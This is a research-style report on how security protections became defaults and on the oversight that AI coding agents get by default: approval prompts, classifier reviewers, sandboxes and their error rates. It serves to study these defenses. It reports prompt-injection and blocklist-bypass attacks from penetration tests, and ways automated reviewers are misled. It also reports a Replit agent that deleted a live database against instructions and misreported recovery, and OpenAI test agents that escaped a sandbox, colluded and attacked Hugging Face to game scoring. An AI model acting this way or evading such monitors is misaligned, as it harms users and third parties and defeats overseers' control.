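Comparing privileged mode with root access gives some idea of how much the default matters. Privileged mode is off by default, and Fairwinds (2023) found that 87% of organisations left it off, "likely for this reason". Containers are allowed to run as root by default, and many organisations leave that permission on for most of their programs. The comparison is imperfect because few programs need privileged mode, while developers have built many images to run as root.

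Direct regulation had little to do with which isolation settings are on by default. The Center for Internet Security and NIST publish advice on containers, but neither can fine a company for ignoring it. The advice has some force when a customer or auditor insists on a checklist. OMB asked federal agencies only for plans to separate their applications.

Vendors chose to turn protections on by default when doing so added little burden and rarely broke anything, as with Docker's filter, or when an escape would harm the vendors themselves, as with Lambda and Cloud Run. Neither condition holds for most of the settings still off in Kubernetes. Its developers face the same incentives as cloud providers do with permissions, because administrators would blame them if an upgrade broke a program, but not if their own company had left a setting off.

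Amazon avoided some of this trouble with its storage buckets by changing the default only for new buckets. Kubernetes could do the same for new clusters, but it would help less because companies often move old programs into them, and those programs might still need root or a blocked system call.

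## How much did breaches, rules and vendors each contribute?

Vendors did the most to spread the older protections, usually once a change was cheap and unlikely to break their customers' software. Breaches had more influence on the timing. Rules changed security practices at the organisations they covered, but worked poorly where nobody checked the results. Several causes acted at once, so nobody can assign each a percentage, but comparing the four histories shows where each explanation fails.

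| | Web encryption | Least privilege in the cloud | Zero trust | Container isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering harm | Firesheep (2010), Snowden's disclosures (2013) | Capital One theft (2019), Snowflake thefts (2024) | Aurora attack on Google (2009–10), OPM theft, SolarWinds (2020) | Flaws that let programs escape, such as runC (2019) |
| Who acted | Browser makers, Let's Encrypt, hosting companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Snowflake | Google for itself, the White House for federal agencies | Docker, Google, Amazon |
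| What they switched on | Automatic certificates, browser warnings | Blocks on public storage and a second login step, but not narrow permissions | Checks on every request at Google, stronger logins at agencies | Docker's system-call filter, separate kernels in some cloud services |
| Who paid | Let's Encrypt and hosting companies | Providers for shared settings, customers for working out permissions | Each organisation | Vendors, plus customers whose software broke |
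| Can outsiders check? | Yes, with any browser | Public storage yes, permissions no | Some logins and websites, but not internal networks | Mostly no |
| How far it got | 95% to 99% of Chrome page visits by about 2020 | About half of Amazon's servers enforced the safer metadata service in 2025; many roles were still too broad | 5 of 22 large civilian agencies had complete plans in August 2026 | Filter on in Docker, off in Kubernetes |

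Web encryption is the only one of the four that became nearly universal, and it is also the easiest to check from outside. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but being easy to check plausibly helped it spread. Chrome can detect that a site lacks HTTPS and warn visitors, but it can't tell whether the site's database account has too many permissions.

### How long each step took

The lags in this table run from the date in the second column.

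| Measure | Harm widely known | Fix available | Default or requirement | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2010 (Firesheep) | 1994, but free and automatic only in 2015 (5 years) | 2026 in Chrome (16 years) | About 2020 (10 years) |
| Version 2 of Amazon's metadata service | Mid-2019 (Capital One) | November 2019 (4 months) | Not on every new server in 2025 | About half of servers in 2025 (6 years) |
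| Two-step login at Snowflake | 2024 | Already available | Autumn 2024 for new accounts (months) | No figure |
| Zero trust in US agencies | 2016 (House report on the OPM theft) | 2020 (4 years) | January 2022 (6 years) | Not by August 2026 (10 years) |
| User namespaces in Kubernetes | February 2019 (runC) | April 2026 (7 years) | Still off | No figure |

Some of these lags would be longer if measured from earlier dates. Engineers understood cookie theft before Firesheep, and Google had protected its own metadata service years before the Capital One theft.

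A quick fix can still spread slowly, as version 2 of the metadata service did.

HTTPS was widely used about six years before Chrome made it the default, and Chrome's change affected only the last few per cent of connections. Earlier defaults at hosting companies such as Cloudflare did more to move sites that had never used encryption to HTTPS.

### Did breaches force the changes?

The Snowflake thefts are the clearest example of a breach that produced a default. Snowflake already offered two-step login, so within months it could turn it on by default for new accounts.

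Container isolation does not fit this explanation well. No famous theft prompted Docker to turn on its filter or Amazon to give each Lambda function its own kernel. Even after the runC flaw, Kubernetes took seven years to finish user namespaces. A very large breach can also change little. The OPM theft led at first only to a recommendation.

Political scientists have studied why some disasters change policy and others don't. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals possible harm to it, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. In *After Disaster*, he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

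*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract intense attention but seldom change the law, partly because opposing groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Research reviewed in the paper suggests that a single event is usually not enough to change policy, and that change tends to follow repeated experience of the same failure. The federal zero trust order fits that pattern, since it came after the SolarWinds breach rather than after the earlier breach at OPM.

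Kingdon also explained why it helps to have a remedy ready. He described three "streams" that develop separately: the problems people worry about, the solutions specialists work on, and the political mood. A policy window opens when all three come together, and it usually closes soon after.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can shift in days, but a solution may need years of revision before it is workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who must approve it. Its supporters therefore have to develop it in advance and wait for a suitable problem. Officials may also lose interest in a problem unless they know a solution exists. After the SolarWinds breach, the White House had a solution ready in NIST's guidance, which did not exist at the time of the OPM theft.

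The theory explains past changes better than it predicts future ones. Once a policy has changed, it is easy to find three streams that came together. Birkland calls disasters "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will matter. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied the theory between 2000 and 2014, and they ask whether such a flexible metaphor can be made precise enough to test. Kingdon was writing about the US federal government, while companies made most of the changes in the four histories. A company still needs a working fix before it changes a default, but it doesn't need a vote in Congress.

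### What a breach costs the company

If customers left companies that lost their data, breaches would give every company a strong reason to improve its security. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers left Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, after its 2014 breach. Thieves had used a supplier's stolen login to get into its network, installed malicious software on its tills and taken 56 million card numbers.

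The researchers obtained records of debit card purchases at 302 stores for the 20 weeks around the announcement. All the stores belonged to the breached company, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The researchers instead compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with the 114 that were farther away. Angry customers could easily switch only where a Lowe's was nearby, so a boycott should have reduced sales more at those stores.

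They found no such difference. The estimated effect on sales was about zero, but their standard errors imply a 95% range from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%, so the study could have missed a sizeable loss. The figures for store visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any drop in customers that was equal across both groups of stores.

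Other companies recovered too. TJX, the owner of TJ Maxx, reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007, which involved more than 47 million customer records. A year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

By the end of 2009, 45 US states required companies to tell people when their data had been stolen, hoping that the publicity would improve security. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

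They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not. They also accounted for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. In a working version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues estimated the effect at 5.7% (95% range 1.7% to 9.8%) and found that stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

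The working version counted complaints about all identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet, so its percentage describes all reported identity theft. If the laws affected only cases that began with a breach, and those made up 35% of the total, a 6.1% overall fall would mean a fall of about 17% in those cases.

This is better evidence than any of the four histories provides, because it has a comparison group. It still measures identity theft, not security, so it can't show whether companies protected data better or people who received a letter checked their accounts more carefully. But fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint accepted its offer of free credit monitoring, which suggests that many did not check more carefully.

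### Did rules force the changes?

Zero trust in the US government fits this explanation best, because agencies had to produce plans that most would probably not have written otherwise. Most of the audited agencies still missed the deadline for complete plans by nearly two years or more. Web encryption fits worst, because the 2015 federal rule covered only government sites and HTTPS spread across the rest of the web without a similar law.

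Private rules can have more force than public ones. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard use contracts to impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) on businesses that handle card data. A shop that cannot take cards loses much of its trade, so the networks are gatekeepers, as Chrome is. The standard applied to Home Depot and did not prevent the 2014 theft. That one failure doesn't show how many other thefts the standard stopped, and because it applies to nearly every shop that takes cards, researchers have few similar shops outside the standard for comparison.

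Insurers took longer to have an effect. In 2001 the security writer Bruce Schneier imagined a future in which every organisation insured its network and got a discount for protecting it well. Insurers became much more demanding about 20 years later, when claims became expensive because of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. By October 2021 nearly every insurer was asking for multi-factor login, according to PropertyCasualty360's *For cyber insurance, it's MFA or the highway* (2021).

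In *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (2023), Mott, Turner and colleagues gathered the views of 96 professionals through interviews and a workshop, mainly about the British cyber insurance market. They concluded that ransomware losses had led insurers to raise their entry requirements, which probably pushed applicants to adopt multi-factor login and better backups. The stricter requirements also left some organisations unable to get suitable cover. In 2022 only 43% of British businesses had any form of cyber insurance, so most were not bound by insurers' requirements.

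It is harder to show that insurance made customers safer. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, cites a survey by Sophos, which sells security products, in which 76% of companies had spent more on security in order to apply for cover. The association also says the incentive can fail, for example because a company is unlikely to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy that pays out at most $100,000.

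*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that over eight years, the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios (the share of premiums paid out in claims) that averaged 29% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened as ransomware surged in 2020. The paper argues that good pricing alone cannot explain such large differences, and that the insurers' security requirements and advice must have helped. But careful insurers also turn away risky applicants, which lowers their claims without making anyone more secure. Many scholars doubt that insurers reduce harm overall, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurer will pay the ransom.

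In May 2024, 68 software makers signed a voluntary Secure by Design pledge run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as ExecutiveGov (2024) reported. According to CISA, the first of the pledge's seven goals is for each company to show within a year that it has taken steps to measurably increase the use of multi-factor login. The goals are not legally binding, and CISA can do little if a company ignores some of them, as ITPro noted in *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program*.

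CISA's secure-by-design pledge had grown to 367 signatories by July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*, signatories said they had made significant improvements in the first six months. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* include Amazon's wider login requirements. But these are the companies' own accounts, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all tightening their login rules that year. The pledge may have hastened those changes or only given companies a place to announce them.

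### Did vendors act once it was cheap?

This explanation fits web encryption best. After Let's Encrypt cut the cost of a certificate to a few cents, hosting companies could protect thousands of customers' sites at a time. It also fits Docker's filter, which rarely broke anything.

Amazon's metadata service is the most awkward case. Many servers apparently didn't need version 1, but Amazon left it on for them because it couldn't be sure which ones did, and it would have been blamed for any that broke. A vendor may therefore hold back a change that would cause little disruption on average if a few customers could face an expensive failure.

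The ease of changing a default also doesn't explain when a vendor changes it. Snowflake made two-step login the default after the thefts, but it could have done so just as easily before them.

### DNSSEC, a protection that stalled

The four histories are a biased sample because they were chosen with hindsight and cover protections that at least partly succeeded. None has a control group. Whatever they have in common may also be true of protections that failed. DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions) is a useful check because it had a known threat, a published remedy and a government mandate, yet most websites still don't use it.

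The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as bakery.example into the numerical address of a server. In 1990 a researcher reported that an attacker could plant a false address in a resolver, the server that looks up names for users and stores the answers. Visitors would then go to the attacker's server without noticing. DNSSEC adds a digital signature to each answer, and the resolver can check that signature. The operator of the level above, here ".example", vouches for the key that made the signature.

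Engineers published the first standard in 1997 and the current one in 2005. In August 2008, Dan Kaminsky presented a serious new attack on DNS. That month, OMB (2008) told federal agencies to sign all their .gov domains by December 2009. By Kingdon's reasoning, these conditions were close to ideal, because the problem had suddenly become urgent, a solution was ready and the government was willing to act.

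A year and a half after the deadline, only 23% of federal websites had complied, and an official said enforcement had not been very strict, according to Nextgov's *Most federal websites fail to install add-ons for thwarting site redirects* (2011).

Monitoring seems to have helped. *Progress of DNS Security Deployment in the Federal Government* (Rose, 2012) describes a team, formed in April 2011, that trained administrators. The team also supported a programme that sent weekly reports to administrators and monthly ones to their agencies' technology chiefs. By March 2012, 54% of federal domains had working signatures. Scans found 72 errors in a month in spring 2011 and 15 in a similar month a year later. But agencies were also closing domains they no longer needed, which would have raised the percentage, and Rose had no unmonitored group for comparison.

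DNSSEC adoption stayed low outside government. In 2025 only 7% of domains had the link to their parent domain that DNSSEC requires, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) from APNIC, which manages internet addresses for the Asia-Pacific region. In *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), APNIC's chief scientist, Geoff Huston, estimated that signatures were checked in only about 1% of lookups, because about 3.2% of lookups were for signed names and about a third of users had resolvers that checked signatures. By then more than 97% of web requests used TLS.

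Huston's explanation is economic. DNS operators bear the costs of DNSSEC, while browsers and other applications usually cannot detect whether anyone has checked a signature, so they have to verify the site another way, which TLS already does. DNSSEC may therefore have stalled partly because people needed it less, which makes it an imperfect comparison with the four histories.

Adopting DNSSEC also creates a risk of outages. An unsigned domain works normally and produces no browser warning, but a mistake in a signed one can make it unreachable. In January 2012, customers of the internet provider Comcast could not reach nasa.gov because NASA had mishandled a key change. Edward Lewis, one of DNSSEC's original designers, argued in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (Lewis, 2024) that engineers should treat low adoption as a criticism of the design rather than assume operators need more education.

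DNSSEC's design only partly explains how widely it is used. About 60% of the Netherlands' .nl domains used it in 2023, compared with 4.3% of .com domains. APNIC Labs attributes the Dutch figure to incentives, including financial ones. Dutch hosting companies may differ in other ways, but they used the same protocol.

Software can now set up and renew DNSSEC automatically, much as Let's Encrypt does for certificates. The operators of several national domains, including Switzerland's .ch and Sweden's .se, already use it. The operator of .com needs approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, to do the same. ICANN had not given it when APNIC described the problem in February 2026, and .com then accounted for 42% of the world's domain names.

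## What oversight do AI agents get by default today?

AI vendors have begun to turn on agent oversight by default, much as hosting companies did with HTTPS. In late 2026, two leading products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, checked risky actions without any setup. Only Codex also isolated the agent by default. Both products let the agent act with the user's own access instead of giving it a separate identity.

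Both are coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Most published evidence is about this kind of agent, and some of it may not apply to agents that do other work, such as paying invoices.

### From model output to action

A language model only produces text. The program around it, often called a harness, turns some of that text into actions. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the model responds with a "force push", a command that overwrites the project's shared history and can erase colleagues' work. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code handles such a command.

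1. *Tool call.* The model's output contains a structured request that names a tool (here, the command line) and the exact command.
2. *Fixed rules.* The harness compares the command with rules that the developer or an administrator has written. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule produces an approval prompt, and an "allow" rule usually lets it through.
3. *Routine actions.* If no rule applies, the harness lets the agent read the project's files. In auto mode the agent can also edit most of them, but in manual mode most edits need approval.
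4. *Review.* Most other actions, including the force push, go to a reviewer. In manual mode this is the developer, who gets an approval prompt. In auto mode it is a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the action.
5. *Execution.* If the reviewer allows the command, the operating system runs it. A sandbox, if one is on, limits the files and network addresses the command can reach.
6. *Log and result.* The harness keeps a transcript of the session. In auto mode, another check scans the result for planted instructions before the model reads it.

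In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks force pushes unless the user has clearly asked for one. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds files and web pages because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

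Codex lets its agent work freely inside a sandbox and requires approval only for actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

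Each design leaves a different gap. Codex does not review commands that delete unsaved work inside the project. Claude Code's classifier reviews such commands, but if it wrongly allows a harmful one while the sandbox is off, the command runs with the developer's full access.

### What customers get if they change nothing

The table draws on Anthropic's documentation from October and November 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June.

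| Part of oversight | Claude Code (October–November 2026) | Codex on a developer's computer (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Acts with the developer's own access | Acts with the developer's own access, within the sandbox |
| Permission limits | Can read files and edit the project, with a prompt the first time it reads elsewhere | Can read files and edit the project, but needs approval to edit elsewhere or use the network |
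| Isolation | Off | On, with no network access for commands |
| Activity log | A transcript on the developer's computer | Export of detailed records to the company's own systems is off |
| Approval or automated monitoring | A classifier reviews risky actions | The developer approves them, and automated review is optional |
| Means to stop | Returns to asking the developer after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | The developer can refuse a request |

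Later sources agree about Codex's sandbox. Brethof AI's *Codex CLI review* found it on by default on Linux, and Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, describes versions for macOS, Linux and Windows. The review also notes that Codex sends usage data to OpenAI unless the user opts out. A customer's security team, by contrast, has to set up its own export to get information about the agent.

Claude Code now starts in auto mode for customers who run it through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic initially excluded these customers to give their administrators time to review the change. The default applies only to Claude Code, not to every agent that customers build on these platforms. The platforms' own defaults can weaken security, as with the long-lived keys that Microsoft Foundry generates automatically.

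Anthropic treats unattended agents differently. When a script starts Claude Code, or a company builds its own agent with Anthropic's development kit, recent versions start in manual mode. Since nobody is there to answer a prompt, the harness refuses any action that needs approval unless the company has arranged for something to approve it. This is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

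It is harder to say what oversight open-source agents get by default, because anyone can install and modify them. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw with sandboxing, automated review, a separate agent identity and monitoring. But it assembled these protections for its own use and has many security engineers, so its setup isn't evidence of what an ordinary OpenClaw user gets.

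### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Claude Code used to ask before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts; an earlier post gave 93%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they were not simply agreeing to everything.

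Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many similar prompts. The rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer, which cannot get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

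The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer protecting a real database would probably do better. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, a safeguard that failed six times out of seven in a test is a poor one to rely on alone.

Many users had already stopped relying on approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically. Often the rule covered every Python program, which is nearly the same as approving everything, since a Python program can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

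OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues mention one settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals.

Reviewing an agent's code is no substitute for checking its actions, because the finished code may show no trace of a command that copied a password file. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

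One remedy is to prompt users less often, much as Chrome made its warnings rare enough to be worth reading. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, reported that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in internal testing. But users have to turn the sandbox on and then, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, choose a mode that lets sandboxed commands run without asking.

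### How often automated reviewers are wrong

The other remedy is to let software answer the prompts. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and began making it the default that August. OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April, and by August users could turn it on with a single option when starting Codex, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026).

Both companies have published error rates for their own reviewers.

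| Test | Share of dangerous actions the reviewer caught |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases in which Claude did more than the user wanted | 83% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 89% |
| Anthropic: artificial attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 93% |
| OpenAI: artificial cases in which the agent did too much | 90.3% |
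| OpenAI: artificial prompt injections aimed at running code or stealing data | 99.3% |

The table cannot show which company's reviewer is better because the cases differ. The first row is the most realistic, but it covers only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also comes from an earlier version of auto mode.

That version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests in a month and ten of them are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would stop about eight of those and let two through. It would also block about 40 harmless requests, which is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to continue.

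In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

In the experiment with paid testers, people stopped only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed, while the classifier stopped 800 that people approved. Using both would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It acknowledged in the earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt.

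Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to hijack each agent through prompt injection. None succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with permission checks off. Because so few attacks succeeded without auto mode, the test provides little evidence of how well auto mode stops them.

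The results for Codex are better evidence of the value of such protections. Attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, about 70% less often. Some of that drop may be due to the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also warn that Auto-review isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

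### Why one sandbox is on and the other is off

Anthropic has argued that any reviewer of this kind will miss some attacks, so limiting what an agent can reach is also necessary. The company says it has put most of its engineering effort into such containment, but the sandbox in Claude Code is still off by default.

Anthropic's explanation resembles that of the Kubernetes developers. Each new tool may need its own settings, and tools that need access to the network or the rest of the computer can stop working. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, according to Anthropic's sandbox documentation. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead.

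OpenAI's experience suggests that the compatibility problem is manageable. In its illustration, about 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox. On Linux, Codex also uses seccomp, the system-call filter that Kubernetes leaves off by default. But OpenAI had an easier task than Kubernetes, because Codex can request approval when a command needs to leave the sandbox, while a blocked program in a Kubernetes container would fail.

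Users can also add a sandbox from outside the agent. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, the programmer Willison (2026) released three prototypes that confine commands run by Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent Pi to the folders and websites the user allows.

A sandbox around shell commands does little to contain an agent that works mainly through outside services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools such as a calendar or an accounting system. Codex added support for the protocol's July 2026 version in August. In Claude Code, the programs that provide these tools, called MCP servers, run outside the sandbox even on the user's own computer.

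MCP lets a tool carry labels that describe its effects. Codex always asks for approval before using a tool labelled as destructive. Claude Code asks the user if a tool carries a label requiring it, even if the user has written a rule to allow that tool. These protections depend on the tool's developer adding the label. If a payment tool's developer leaves it out, the invoice agent may be able to send money without a person's approval.

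### What testers found behind the defaults

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts by IBM researchers to break into two commercial agent products in 2025. The first product fixed reported bugs in software projects on GitHub. Anyone who could report a bug could hide instructions inside an empty web link. The project's owner saw a normal report and asked the agent to deal with it, but the agent also read the hidden instructions.

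The agent could run only approved commands, and the developers had blocked risky options, such as the `-exec` option of a file-search command. But they had not blocked `-ok`, which can also run other programs. The researchers used such gaps to take control of the agent's container. From there they could reach cloud storage with copies of other customers' projects.

The developers relied on user consent, reasoning that users who asked the agent to review a report were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the owner could not have meaningfully consented to instructions that the page did not show.

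The second product let customers build their own agents. Its Kubernetes containers placed no limits on outgoing connections and filtered few system calls. Some data remained after a customer's session ended and could have reached another customer. The company had imposed few restrictions because it assumed customers would add safeguards before putting their agents to real use.

Two products are too few to describe the market, and both may have improved since 2025. But lists of banned commands seem weak in general. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which between 69% and 98.6% were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

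Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the security of agents' actions into 17 categories. Six papers dealt with access control and five with isolation, but no category covered approval prompts or the automated reviewers that are replacing them. Rashidi searched for terms such as "sandbox" and "access control", so other search terms might have found more papers on approval and review. The result still fits the earlier survey of permission systems, in which researchers favoured strict enforcement by software but commercial agents rarely used it. Most of the evidence on automated review therefore comes from the companies that sell it.

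### Who is responsible for which part

The Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. It divides responsibility among the developers of models and agents, the organisations that deploy them, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can make agents safe on its own.

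For example, when Claude Code runs on Amazon Bedrock, four parties share responsibility for oversight. Anthropic writes the classifier's rules. Amazon provides access to the models, and if a customer's account cannot use the model the classifier runs on, the classifier's checks can fail repeatedly. The customer's administrator tells the classifier which servers to trust and can turn auto mode off. The developer chooses a mode within those limits.

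Dividing responsibility this way can leave gaps, as in IBM's second test, where the platform left safeguards to its customers. Claude Code's harness handles one such gap by blocking the action if a customer's own network equipment cuts off a response before the classifier's verdict arrives.

### Where each part is stuck

| Part | Stage in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Recommended | Agents borrow the user's access, and NIST is still working out how a separate identity should work |
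| Permission limits | Partly on by default | Vendors can block what is dangerous for nearly everyone, but do not know what each task needs |
| Isolation | On by default in Codex, available in Claude Code | Some tools stop working in a sandbox |
| Activity logs | On by default as a local transcript in Claude Code, available as a central record in Codex | A company has to set up somewhere to send the records and someone to read them |
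| Approval or automated monitoring | On by default | People stop reading, and automated reviewers miss some dangerous actions |
| Means to stop | Partly on by default | An agent without its own credentials is hard to cut off separately from its user |

Agent permissions follow the same pattern as cloud account permissions. Claude Code's classifier now blocks agents from requesting credentials from a cloud server's metadata service because few coding tasks need them. The Capital One attacker requested credentials in the same way.

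The transcripts also do not meet the standard in the five-country guidance, under which agents could not write to their logs. In auto mode the classifier blocks Claude from altering its transcripts, but the classifier is a model that sometimes makes mistakes.

Some companies, including OpenAI, go further than the defaults. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in the sandbox and turns on Auto-review for them. Administrators at other organizations can set similar rules. Where they haven't, users can turn off nearly all of either product's checks with one startup option, and neither vendor refuses customers who do so.

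Auto mode went from preview to default in less than five months, much faster than Amazon moved its customers to version 2 of its metadata service. This is probably mainly because auto mode saves users work. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopt it complete about 25% more code changes. A sandbox or a separate identity requires extra work from users first, which also slowed adoption of the older protections.

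## Have the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 already forced a change?

The agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 have changed how AI companies test their own agents, but few of the settings that ordinary customers get. In the most serious incident, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. California has sued OpenAI over the break-in, and other authorities are asking questions, but none of this had produced a binding result by early December.

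### What would count as a major incident

Whether oversight can still become standard "before a disaster" depends on what counts as a disaster. Three criteria seem reasonable. First, the incident must do serious harm to people outside the company running the agent, such as deaths, heavy financial losses or the failure of a service that many depend on. Second, it must be visible to officials and the public, as with Birkland's focusing events. Third, it must be clearly linked to missing oversight, because otherwise nobody knows which default to change.

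The Capital One theft meets all three.

### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted his company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) reported that the agent had also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

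The agent's oversight lacked permission limits and an enforced approval step. Lemkin had told the agent to wait for him, but no software stopped it from going ahead. He found the deletion himself during an experiment that NDTV says lasted 12 days, so it went unnoticed for days at most.

Two days after Lemkin posted about the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that it "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating customers' development databases from those holding live data. It also improved its tools for undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

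Replit made the separation a new default for ordinary users within days of the incident. It could act quickly because nearly every customer benefits from a separate development database, and Replit does not need to know what is in it. Snowflake could act quickly on two-step login for much the same reason.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent attacks a practice target and retrieves a hidden piece of data to prove it succeeded. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and was relying on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents found ways around both restrictions.

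METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, within four hours according to Greenblatt (2026), but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had done so.

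Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents rarely gave up when they could not succeed honestly, and those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

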